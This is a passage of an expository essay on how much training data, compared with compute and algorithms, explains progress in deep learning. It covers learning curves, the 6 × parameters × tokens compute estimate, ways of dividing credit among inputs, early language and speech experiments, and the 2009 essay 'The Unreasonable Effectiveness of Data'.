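# The Role of Data in Deep Learning Progress and the "Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

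## Data, compute and algorithms as explanations of progress

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. It uses neural networks, programs with anywhere from thousands to more than a trillion adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets these parameters by working through a large collection of examples called the training set. Training sets have grown enormously since 2000, and many researchers hold that this growth, more than any new idea, explains why the systems became good. The slogan for this view, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", is the title of a 2009 essay by researchers at Google. A rival account attributes progress mainly to computing power, or compute. Some of the best-known AI forecasts are compute-centric, meaning that they predict when AI will gain new abilities mainly by estimating when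 enough compute will be available.

Both accounts draw on the same short list of causes. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The paper's example is GPT-3, a text generator made by OpenAI. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text (the data). They designed a network with about 175 billion parameters that predicts the next word (the algorithm), and they ran it on high-performance computers for days (the compute).

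### How a model is trained and tested

Suppose a programmer wants a model that tells cats from dogs. She has 10,000 photographs, and a person has given each one a label, the correct answer "cat" or "dog". She puts 2,000 aside and trains the model on the other 8,000.

The parameters start at random values. The computer runs a photograph through the network, which outputs a probability, say 0.3 for "cat". The label is "cat", so the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts, is high. The training procedure works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each parameter would have lowered the loss, moves each one a little in that direction, and goes on to more photographs. One full pass through all 8,000 photographs is an epoch, and training may take many epochs.

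The next step is to test the network on the 2,000 photographs not used in training. A network with enough parameters can memorise the labels of all 8,000 training photographs and still mislabel new ones, so only unseen examples show whether it has learned anything general. If it labels 1,800 of the 2,000 correctly, its accuracy is 90% and its error is 10%.

The data here are the 8,000 photographs with their labels, and the compute is all the arithmetic done during training. The term "algorithms" covers the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Language models are trained in the same way on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

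### Learning curves

To find out how more data would affect her model, the programmer can retrain it on 1,000 photographs, then 2,000, then 4,000, and test each version on the same 2,000 unseen photographs. A learning curve plots the resulting error or accuracy against the size of the training set. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used this procedure at the Chinese company Baidu, roughly doubling the training set at each step and using the same test set throughout. They distinguish this curve from a plot of error against the number of training steps, which shows how long a model needs to learn one particular dataset. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes the point that the horizontal axis has to be clear before anyone argues about whether learning is "exponential" or follows a "power law".

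A common description of the curve is a power law with a floor:

e(m) = a × m^b + c

Here m is the number of training examples and e(m) is the error on unseen ones. The constant a sets the overall height of the curve. The exponent b is negative and determines how fast error falls. The constant c is the error that remains no matter how much data is added, for instance because some photographs are ambiguous or mislabeled. The formula is also used outside computer science. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) applies it to models that predict how cancer cells react to drugs.

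If a = 10, b = −0.5 and there is no floor, the error with 2,500 examples is 10 divided by the square root of 2,500, which is 0.2, or 20%. With 10,000 examples it is 10%, and with 40,000 it is 5%. Quadrupling the data halves the error because 4 to the power −0.5 is one half. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes 100 times the data. With a floor of 4 percentage points, the three errors become 24%, 14% and 9%, and even a million examples leave an error of 5%.

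Theoretical work often predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the exponents Hestness and colleagues measured in real applications were mostly much closer to zero. They also found that the power law describes only the middle of the learning curve. With very few examples a model does no better than guessing, and with enough examples its error should level off at a minimum.

The other common description is log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of the data by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points of accuracy. This cannot hold forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Over a short range, though, it can be hard to tell from a power law with a small exponent. With b = −0.1 and an error of 40%, three doublings of the data reduce the error to 37.3%, 34.8% and 32.5%. The gains are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3 points, which would look equal on a noisy plot. Hestness and colleagues thought it curious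 that another team had, in the same year, described accuracy on images as growing logarithmically with data, but the two descriptions may disagree less than they seem to.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* offers a simple model of why error might fall as a power law, in which a learner has to master many separate situations. If there are 1,000 equally common situations and each takes one example to master, the share still unmastered after D examples is about e^(−D/1000). That is 37% after 1,000 examples and 2% after 4,000, a much faster decline than any power law. But if a few situations are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language, the learner soon masters the common ones but keeps meeting new rare ones for a very long time, and error falls as a power law.

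Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that no single formula describes how performance changes with the amount of training data in every case. In some of the cases they collected, performance got worse with more data.

### Why a figure for compute already contains the data

For language models there is a simple approximation of training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary multiplications and additions of a computer:

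training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To predict one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The estimate ignores some smaller computations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

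GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. For the largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and the published figure is 3.8 × 10^25. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. For these models, researchers usually count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

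| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 9.4 × 10^24 |

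The number of training tokens is one of the factors multiplied to give compute, so data and compute are less separate than the two accounts of progress suggest. If a developer keeps the model the same size and uses ten times the compute, it processes ten times the text. If it splits a hundredfold increase evenly, the model and the amount of text each grow tenfold. A chart of performance against compute therefore includes the effect of data, without showing how large that effect is. Gopher and Chinchilla, both from DeepMind, used almost the same compute, but Chinchilla processed four times as many tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed twice as many tokens as the largest Llama 3.1 model, with about a quarter of the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats model size and token count as competing uses of one compute budget.

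### Tokens processed and distinct tokens

The formula counts all tokens processed, including repeats. A model that passes R times through a training set of U distinct tokens processes R × U tokens. For a model with one billion parameters and a training set of 20 billion distinct tokens, one epoch takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and four epochs take 4.8 × 10^20. One epoch over 80 billion distinct tokens also takes 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the compute figure is the same whether the developer found 60 billion new tokens or repeated the old ones. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classic formulas relating performance to compute left this distinction implicit because they assumed that fresh text was plentiful.

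Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared the value of repeated and fresh tokens in small models, of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so repeating the data once loses little, but the value declines with further repetition. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half a fresh one after four to five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Their fitted curves predict that, with only half a billion distinct tokens, a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs reaches the lowest loss. Beyond that point, within the range they studied, extra compute makes the model worse, whether it is used for a larger model or for more repetition.

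The formula also has no term for the quality of the text. A trillion tokens of spam take as much compute to process as a trillion tokens of textbooks. Forecasters commonly split progress into compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. In this split, the quantity of data falls under compute and its quality under algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to the name and proposes three terms: compute, algorithms and data. He argues from experience in the field, without detailed measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, prefers "software progress" for any reduction in the compute needed to reach a given ability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data.

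### Three meanings of credit

People who say that data or compute "drove" progress may mean quite different things.

Crediting progress to data, compute or algorithms can mean that the input was the bottleneck at a certain date: more of it would have helped, and more of the others would not. Kaplan and colleagues found that performance improved smoothly with each of model size, data and compute only as long as the other two were not limiting it. The bottleneck shifted in speech recognition experiments by Hestness and colleagues, where a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recorded speech, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. A developer using the smaller model needed more recordings if they had 100 hours, but a bigger model if they had 500.

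Credit can also mean the setback, which is how much performance would fall if one input went back to an earlier state while the others stayed the same. Millidge argues that a model of GPT-4's scale would be substantially worse on every benchmark if it were trained on GPT-3's kind of data, even expanded to GPT-4's quantity. He adds that probably nobody has ever trained such a model. Setbacks do not have to add up to 100%. *The causal pie model*, which applies an idea of the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman to biology, uses the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source. The lamp won't light if any one of them is missing, so each is 100% responsible for the light and the total is 500%.

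When a joint gain is divided among its causes, the shares must add up to the whole. The geneticist R. C. Lewontin described an obstacle to this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

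In each of two hypothetical cases, accuracy rises from 50% to 80% when a developer has both new data and new compute.

| Inputs | Accuracy if each input needs the other | Accuracy if they work independently |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, old compute | 50% | 50% |
| Old data, new compute | 52% | 60% |
| New data, old compute | 54% | 70% |
| New data, new compute | 80% | 80% |

In the independent case, data contributes 20 points and compute contributes 10, whichever the developer adds first. When each needs the other, their contributions depend heavily on the order. If the developer adds compute first, it contributes 2 points and data contributes 28, or 93% of the gain. If the developer adds data first, it contributes only 4 points, or 13%, and compute contributes 26. Undoing the data increase alone would lose 28 points, and undoing the compute increase alone would lose 26. These setbacks add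 up to 54 points, more than the total gain of 30.

Averaging over the two orders gives data 16 points and compute 14. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses to divide credit in computer vision. It gives each input half of the 24 points that appear only when both are present. That is a reasonable convention, but the four accuracies don't require an even split.

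An experiment can test how strongly real inputs depend on one another. Millidge proposed training a 2022 and a 2025 model recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data with the same compute, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a larger grid of such comparisons. These grids mainly test the effect of which text a model trains on, because at fixed compute, doubling the number of tokens means halving the number of parameters. Any gain from the quantity of data is therefore counted as a gain from compute.

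Comparing existing models can also understate the importance of data. Lewontin warned that a cause that barely varies within a population explains little of the difference among its members, and the same applies to models. If every developer trained on nearly the same scrape of the web, data would explain almost none of the gap between their models, even though all of them would be useless without it.

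How much of deep learning's progress, in each of these three senses, came from larger and better training sets? And have forecasts based on compute attributed to compute some of the progress that came from data?

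## Learning curves in language and speech before deep learning

### Early theory

Much of the theory behind exponents of −0.5 and −1 dates from the early 1990s, when researchers calculated how quickly an idealised learner's error should fall as it sees more examples. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) found four cases, depending on whether the labels are always correct and whether the learner is deterministic (it always gives the same answer to the same input) or stochastic (it answers partly at random).

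| Labels | Machine | Error after t examples | Ten times the data cuts error to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Deterministic, one correct setting of the parameters | a / t | a tenth |
| Always correct | Deterministic, a whole range of correct settings | a / t² | a hundredth |
| Noisy | Deterministic | a / √t | about a third |
| Noisy | Stochastic | c + a / t | c plus a tenth of the rest |

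A simple case suggests where the exponent −1 comes from. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off point on a scale from 0 to 1. After t correctly labelled examples, spread evenly over the scale, the nearest examples on either side of the cut-off are about 1/t apart. The learner can only go wrong on new cases that fall into this gap, so its error is proportional to 1/t. Noise slows learning because the learner has to average it out. For example, Hestness and colleagues derived an exponent of −0.5 for estimating the bias of a weighted coin by counting tosses.

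Amari and his co-authors relied on an approximation from statistical physics. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) found that such approximations generally predict the wrong shape for the learning curve when the network cannot represent the correct rule exactly, which is usually the case in practice.

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, put the theory to use at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1993. They had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and a new version of LeNet, a neural network for reading them. Training it on all the images would take three weeks, and they wanted to know beforehand whether it was worth the time. They assumed that error on unseen examples follows a power law with a floor, while error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

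test error = c + a × m^b

training error = c − a × m^b

Adding the two errors gives 2c, twice the floor. Subtracting them gives 2a × m^b, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A few training runs on small sets, which take little compute, are enough to draw both lines and extend them. From three such points, the team predicted that on the full set the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. When they trained it on the full set, the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

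The exponents Cortes and colleagues measured mostly lay between −0.5 and −1, as the theory predicted. But harder tasks, those with a higher floor, had exponents closer to zero, and no theory explained this. They also warned against using a small training set to choose between learners, because learning curves can cross.

The bottleneck at Bell Labs was compute. The laboratory already had the 60,000 digits, and the shortcut was attractive because training on them took a lot of computation.

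### Choosing between "then" and "than"

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were online, while most language researchers still trained and compared their systems on a million words or fewer. They wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft Research. Better algorithms or more sophisticated clues would have been expensive to develop, so they first tried giving existing algorithms much more data.

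Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, show why a million words had seemed enough. They trained one learner on growing portions of a standard million-word collection, and its curve appeared to level off. Earlier studies of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, had produced similar curves. This impression comes partly from the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, a log-linear curve always seems to flatten, because each additional 100,000 words is a smaller proportional increase than the last.

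The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, using ten sets that included {then, than}, {among, between}, {its, it's} and {weather, whether}. The program replaced every occurrence of either word in a set with a marker, then predicted from the surrounding text which word belonged there. No hand labeling was needed, because well-edited text already contains the correct word.

The two researchers collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose for training, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this problem. They tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and excluded that newspaper from the training set. For each training set size, they drew sentences at random from all the sources to avoid training first on one kind of text and then on another.

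Banko and Brill compared four learners. Winnow and perceptron adjust numerical weights on clues such as nearby words. Naive Bayes counts how often each clue accompanies each candidate word and combines the counts. The memory-based learner is very simple. To fill the gap in "taller ___ him", it looks up which candidate appeared most often between "taller" and "him" in the training text. If that combination never appeared, it tries only the word before the gap, then only the word after it, and finally picks the candidate that is most common overall.

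All four average curves were still rising at a billion words and looked log-linear throughout. Between a million and a billion words, naive Bayes improved from 96.2% to 98.8% on {then, than} and from 81.8% to 90.2% on {among, between}.

Error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for {then, than} and from 18.2% to 9.8% for {among, between}. If both curves were power laws with no error floor, their exponents would be about −0.16 and −0.09, and halving the error would take about 70 times the data for the first pair and about 2,300 times for the second. The theorists' exponent of −0.5 would have cut both errors to about a thirtieth of their starting values. Two points cannot establish the shape of a curve, but they show that error fell much more slowly than the theory had suggested. Hestness and colleagues, who later measured similarly small exponents in deep learning, interpreted the average curves in the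 2001 experiments as power laws.

The smooth average does not show why error fell so slowly. A long tail of rare situations could explain it, but *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* reports that averaging many exponential curves with different rates produces the same shape. The remaining errors are more informative. Banko and Brill examined by hand a sample of those that winnow still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, a useful clue was present but had never occurred in the training text, which fits the long-tail explanation and means that more text could help. In another 42%, such as "It's like you're king of the hill," the clues available to the learner were not enough to determine the right answer, however much text it had seen. These errors form the floor of the curve, which can be lowered only with a better algorithm or better clues. The remaining 1% were mistakes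 in the newspaper text.

### Data against algorithms

The companion paper used five learners without tuning them. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best learner trained on one million. The simple memory-based learner needed only 10 million words to beat all the others at one million. It was among the best at one million words but the worst at a billion. The Bell Labs team had warned that learning curves could cross like this, and the crossing undermined a common kind of paper at the time, in which researchers showed that one system slightly outperformed another on a small standard training set.

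Voting, which combines the scores of several learners, also became less useful as training data grew. It improved accuracy on very small training sets, added little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. One reason is that the learners became more alike. Banko and Brill measured how often one learner is right when another is wrong, and this share fell from 26% at a million words to 16% at a billion. How much an algorithmic improvement helped therefore depended on the amount of training data.

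Learning from more data took more memory, because the stored weights and counts grew with the training set. Hestness and colleagues estimate that for winnow and the memory-based learner they grew roughly as the 0.72 power of the amount of text, so a thousand times the text needs about 145 times the storage. Even with these simple programs, a developer needed a bigger model to take advantage of more data.

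Banko and Brill's experiments do not show that data matters more than algorithms in general. They compare a thousandfold increase in data with the differences among a few simple, existing learners, most of which used much the same clues. They do not test whether money is better spent on data or on research. The task was also unusually favourable, with a handful of possible answers, useful clues close to the gap and unlimited free labels. Banko and Brill called it a prototype for many other language problems, such as deciding which sense of a word an author means, but they did not test those. The parsers whose curves seemed to flatten near a million words might also have kept improving with more data, but nobody had a billion words of parsed sentences to test this.

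They suggested reconsidering the balance between spending on algorithms and spending on training text, and recommended building larger labelled collections and putting less emphasis on comparing methods on small ones.

### What happened without free labels

For most language tasks, people have to label the data. Banko and Brill estimated the cost of tagging the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection. If a program with 95% accuracy tags the words first, and a person takes 5 seconds to confirm a correct tag and 15 seconds to fix a wrong one, the work takes 1.5 million hours and costs $15 million at $10 an hour. If the software could identify exactly which tags were wrong, the cost would drop to about $2 million, and if one correction could also fix ten similar errors, it would drop to $200,000. The two lower figures were a research goal, since they depended on software that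 did not exist.

They also tried two ways to use unlabelled text with less hand labelling. Both start by training ten naive Bayes classifiers on different random samples from a million labelled words. In active learning, a person then labels examples on which the classifiers disagree. Choosing only the most disputed examples produced a training set with too many difficult cases, so they chose half of each batch at random. For the same number of labels, this gave better accuracy than labelling text in the order it came, and the advantage grew with the amount of unlabelled text to choose from.

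The second approach needed no further human labels. When all ten classifiers agreed on an example, the program used their answer as the label and added the example to the training set. Unanimous answers were right 87% of the time, averaged over the four most common pairs, compared with 69% when nine of the ten agreed.

| Training set | Accuracy on {then, than} | Accuracy on {among, between} |
|---|---|---|
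| 1 million labelled words | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| Plus unanimous examples from 5 million words | 95.88% | 83.13% |
| Plus unanimous examples from 10 million words | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| Plus unanimous examples from 100 million words | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| Plus unanimous examples from 500 million words | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion correctly labelled words | 98.78% | 90.21% |

Self-labelling improved accuracy at first, but adding too many self-labelled words reduced it. For {then, than}, accuracy peaked with 100 million additional words and ended below where it had started. For {among, between}, it peaked at 10 million and ended slightly higher than with the labelled words alone. The results were far worse without the requirement that the classifiers agree. When a classifier trained on the original million words labelled 500 million words and the program accepted every label, accuracy fell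 to 76% on the first pair and to 53%, close to chance, on the second.

Banko and Brill suspected that the selected examples were a biased sample. Ten similar classifiers tend to agree on cases that resemble their training data, so selecting those cases fills the training set with easy examples and shared mistakes. Most of the benefit of the billion words therefore came from the correct answers in the text, and more text without those answers was a poor substitute. Researchers later found much better ways to train models without human labels.

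### How much speech a recogniser needs

Speech researchers had come to believe in large training sets earlier. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, reports that "There's no data like more data" was already a much-quoted remark in the field. He says that systems trained on large collections of recordings readily outperformed those built on linguistic knowledge, and that growing computer power had fuelled this approach. But machines still made about ten times as many errors as people. Researchers had once asked for 50 hours of recordings and were now asking for 5,000, and Moore wanted to know how many would be enough.

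Moore took published results from another group, which had trained recognisers on different amounts of speech. With human transcripts as labels, the system got 33.3% of words wrong after one hour of training speech, 20.7% after 33 hours and 18.0% after 123 hours. The results looked close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours, and Moore extended that line.

For comparison, Moore estimated how much speech people hear, using studies of infants and rough assumptions about adult conversation, radio and television. By his figures, a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an eighty-year-old 150,000. A recogniser trained on as much speech as the ten-year-old had heard would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong. To approach zero error, it would need at least 600,000 hours, and as many as 10 million by his most pessimistic extrapolation,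 which is between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that more recordings alone would not be a satisfactory route to human performance, and that the field needed methods that would change the slope of the curve.

The extrapolation is fragile, because no log-linear trend can continue indefinitely, and this one was not quite straight over the measured range. Each tenfold increase in transcribed speech removed about 8 points of error between 1 and 33 hours, but fewer than 5 between 33 and 123 hours. A log-linear fit through the 33-hour and 123-hour points reaches zero error at about 790,000 hours, whereas a power law through the same points gives an error of about 7% there. If the power law is closer to the truth, Moore underestimated how much data the old methods needed, which strengthens his case for new ones.

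The new methods that arrived did not make large training sets unnecessary. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes a deep learning system that outperformed human listeners after training on more than 500 years of continuous speech. That is about 4.4 million hours, or 29 of Moore's lifetimes, which falls within his range. The agreement may be partly luck, since both the system and the test differed from those behind his graph.

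### Translation with two trillion words

The same preference for more data led Google to build much larger collections of text. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, explain that developers had usually built language models from a few billion words at most, and that Google's data centres let its researchers use far more. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, then tested how translation quality changed as they increased the text to as much as two trillion words.

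To translate a French sentence, a system of this type searches for the English sentence e that maximises the product of two probabilities:

P(e) × P(f | e)

The second factor is the probability that e would be translated into the French sentence f. The system estimates it from texts that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the United Nations. The first factor is the probability that e occurs in English, which the system can estimate from any English text. Translated text is scarce because a translator has to produce it, but ordinary English needs no labels, so the team could use a large amount of it.

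The language models of 2007 were tables of word sequences and their frequencies. To estimate how likely "mat" is after "on the", the program divides the number of times "on the mat" occurs in its training text by the number of times "on the" occurs. But most possible sequences never occur, even in a huge collection, and a single zero would make the probability of the whole sentence zero. In a patent application with the same title, Brants and colleagues (2008) describe a remedy that needs little computation. If a sequence is missing, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty, which can be a constant. This closely resembles how the memory-based learner fell back from two neighbouring words to one.

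The resulting scores are not true probabilities, because they do not add up to one. More careful methods correct for this, but the correction takes a lot of computation on a large collection. Skipping it lets many machines each process their own part of the table. The largest tables held about 300 billion sequences, and translation quality, which the team measured by overlap with human translations, was still improving at the largest sizes they tried. As the amount of text grew, the crude method came close to the quality of the best careful one.

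More text thus made up for a weaker algorithm, as it had in the word-choice experiments, but only because the team chose an algorithm simple enough to run on all of the text and had a data centre to run it in. An experiment of this kind cannot separate the effect of the additional text from that of the computing power used to process it.

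## The 2009 essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) offers general advice on building programs that process language, based on Google's experience with speech and translation. The essay is a five-page opinion piece in a computing magazine and contains no new experiments, so its case depends on earlier results and on how well it connects them.

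### The argument

The title alludes to a 1960 article in which the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why simple mathematical formulas explain so much of physics. Fields that study people have not found such formulas. Economists have no equivalent of f = ma, and even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. Halevy and colleagues suggest that theories of language may never be elegant, and that researchers should accept this and use data to supply the detail.

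"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" then asks why speech recognition and translation had gone further than other language tasks. Both are much harder than sorting documents by topic, which requires a program to produce only a few bits of information per document. But people already translate and transcribe every day for their own needs, for instance in the European Union and in television captioning, and each translation or transcript gives researchers an example of an input with its correct output. Nobody routinely marks the part of speech of every word, so researchers have to pay skilled annotators, who work slowly and often disagree. The essay's first lesson is to use data that already exist in bulk instead of hoping for labels. Two successes are weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule agrees with what Banko and Brill found when edited text gave them correct answers without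 annotation.

Halevy and colleagues compare the Brown Corpus, which has a million words of English with hand-corrected part-of-speech tags, to Google's 2006 collection, which has a trillion words from unfiltered web pages, with no tags and many errors. Norvig mentions in *Natural Language Corpus Data* that Google's collection includes LOL cats as well as the works of Dickens and Austen. Halevy and colleagues argue that the collection's size outweighs its faults because it captures even very rare usage.

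Google released counts of words and of sequences up to five words long, rather than the text itself. Franz and Brants list 13.6 million distinct words that each occurred at least 200 times. A word that occurred 200 times appears once in 5 billion words, so a collection the size of the Brown Corpus has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing it.

Such words matter because much web data consists of events that are rare individually but common collectively. Halevy and colleagues therefore think throwing away rare events is almost always a mistake. Google's own release nonetheless left out every word that occurred fewer than 200 times and every five-word sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times.

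"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argues that memorising is a good policy when there is enough text. Translation systems of the time stored huge tables of phrases and their translations, and used general rules only where the rules worked better, as with dates and numbers. The essay ends by recommending unlabelled data, ordinary words as the units of analysis, and nonparametric models, whose size grows with the data. A table of word counts is one such model, because new text adds new rows.

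### Filling holes in photographs

The essay's most striking example is a program that fills the hole left by removing an unwanted object from a photograph, described by Hays and Efros (2008) in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*. The program reduces each picture to a short numerical summary of its colours and edges, compares the damaged picture with every picture in a large collection, which needs no labels, and keeps the most similar scenes. It then searches these scenes for a patch that fits the surroundings of the hole, blends the patch in, and offers the user the 20 best results.

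Hays and Efros's first results, with 10,000 photographs, were very discouraging, but the results improved dramatically with a million. They eventually gathered 2.3 million. The numerical summary of each photograph is crude, so two scenes are reliably alike only when their summaries nearly match, and a small collection rarely contains a match that close.

They also asked 20 people to judge whether pictures were real or manipulated. The viewers judged 37% of the program's pictures to be real, compared with 10% of those made by an older method that reuses parts of the same photograph. They judged only 87% of the untouched photographs to be real.

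Halevy and colleagues infer that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data. The number of possible photographs is enormous, but people care about a limited number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples may cover nearly everything a program needs. The experiment is weak evidence for a threshold because it used only two collection sizes, too few to tell whether results improved suddenly or steadily. Viewers also judged only the results from the large collection.

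Jeremy Pickens, a search researcher, raised a different doubt in the comments on *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a Noisy Channel blog post about the essay. He expected the method to work only for photographs of landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower, because most places appear in very few photographs. Norvig replied that the program doesn't need pictures of the same street, because pictures of other streets will do. The experiment mostly supports Norvig, but the program failed more often on unusual scenes, for which it found no good match.

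The program compares the damaged picture with every photograph in the collection, so a hundred times as many photographs require about a hundred times as many comparisons. Filling one hole would have taken more than an hour on a single processor, so Hays and Efros used 15 processors to cut the time to five minutes.

### The contrast with the Semantic Web

Halevy and colleagues contrasted their approach with the Semantic Web, a project promoted by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. Its supporters wanted publishers to add machine-readable labels to their data, so that a travel program, for example, could read any hotel's dates and prices. The labels come from an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate.

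The essay lists several obstacles. Rival groups promote competing ontologies, some publishers lie, and most small sites lack the skills to add the labels. Writing ontologies is also expensive. Project Halo, which encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it, cost $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding a trillion web pages would cost $10 quadrillion. This estimate overstates the problem, because a hotel that labels its prices does not need to encode anything as complicated as chemistry.

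Labels also leave much of the ambiguity unresolved. A column marked "Company Name" may contain "HP", which could mean Hewlett-Packard or, in a list of stock symbols, Helmerich & Payne. The essay proposes learning such distinctions from tables already on the web. Researchers had extracted 2.5 million distinct sets of column headings from 150 million tables. Two headings that almost never appear in the same table but often appear with the same other headings may be synonyms, as "Company" and "Company Name" are.

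Supporters of the Semantic Web replied quickly. In a comment on Schmoller's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Mirek Sopek objected that an ontology only has to establish that "Joe's Pizza" is a company name, not which of the hundreds of Joe's Pizzas it refers to. That is enough for exchanging records, but not for a search engine that has to find the right restaurant. Stefano Mazzocchi, quoted in The Noisy Channel, pointed out that Google depended on a machine-readable label, the tag that marks a link. Norvig answered that he had nothing against structure, but preferred noisy data from hundreds of millions of people to perfect data from a few researchers. Links also fit his argument, since people add them for their own purposes.

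In *A Reasonable Semantic Web* (2010), Hitzler and van Harmelen conceded that systems based on logical proof would probably not work on messy data at web scale. They suggested machine learning as one alternative, but kept formal logic as the standard for judging the answers.

### Does more data beat better algorithms?

Halevy and colleagues wrote that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less data. People often shorten this to "more data beats better algorithms", but the original comparison changes both the model and the amount of data, so it leaves open what happens when the elaborate model also gets a lot of data. In Banko and Brill's experiment, the simplest of the four learners came last once all of them had a billion words.

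In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google*, Hull (2009) found even the narrower claim too strong and wanted to insert the word "often". He noted that plenty of science relies on elaborate models and little data.

The essay still leaves a role for algorithms. It calls the choice between hand-written grammars and word counts a false dichotomy, and praises systems that combine logic with statistics. One such system found the statements "kale is high in calcium" and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" in a collection of 100 million pages, and combined them to answer a question about which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis.

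Norvig had already rejected a more extreme view that *Wired* attributed to him in 2008, when it quoted him as saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, he calls this a silly statement that he never made. He explains that a spelling corrector can learn from data, but only with a model that assumes, for instance, that small typing errors are more likely than large ones. Pereira also described "data with no theory" as a straw man in *Strings are not Meanings* (2009), a post on his blog, Earning My Turns.

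Hull also objected on practical grounds that some of the essay's examples used records of what people type into Google, which most scientists cannot get, and that much of the biomedical literature was behind paywalls. He thought careful annotation was worth its high cost in fields such as metabolic modelling. Pereira had once been outside Google himself. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig recalls giving a talk on Google's language models when Pereira was still a university professor. Pereira told him, "I feel like I'm a particle physicist and you've got the only super-collider."

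"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" recommends word counts partly because the time needed to compute them grows only in proportion to the data, and many computers can share the work. The algorithms it recommended were also the ones that made the most of Google's data centres.

### Prediction and explanation

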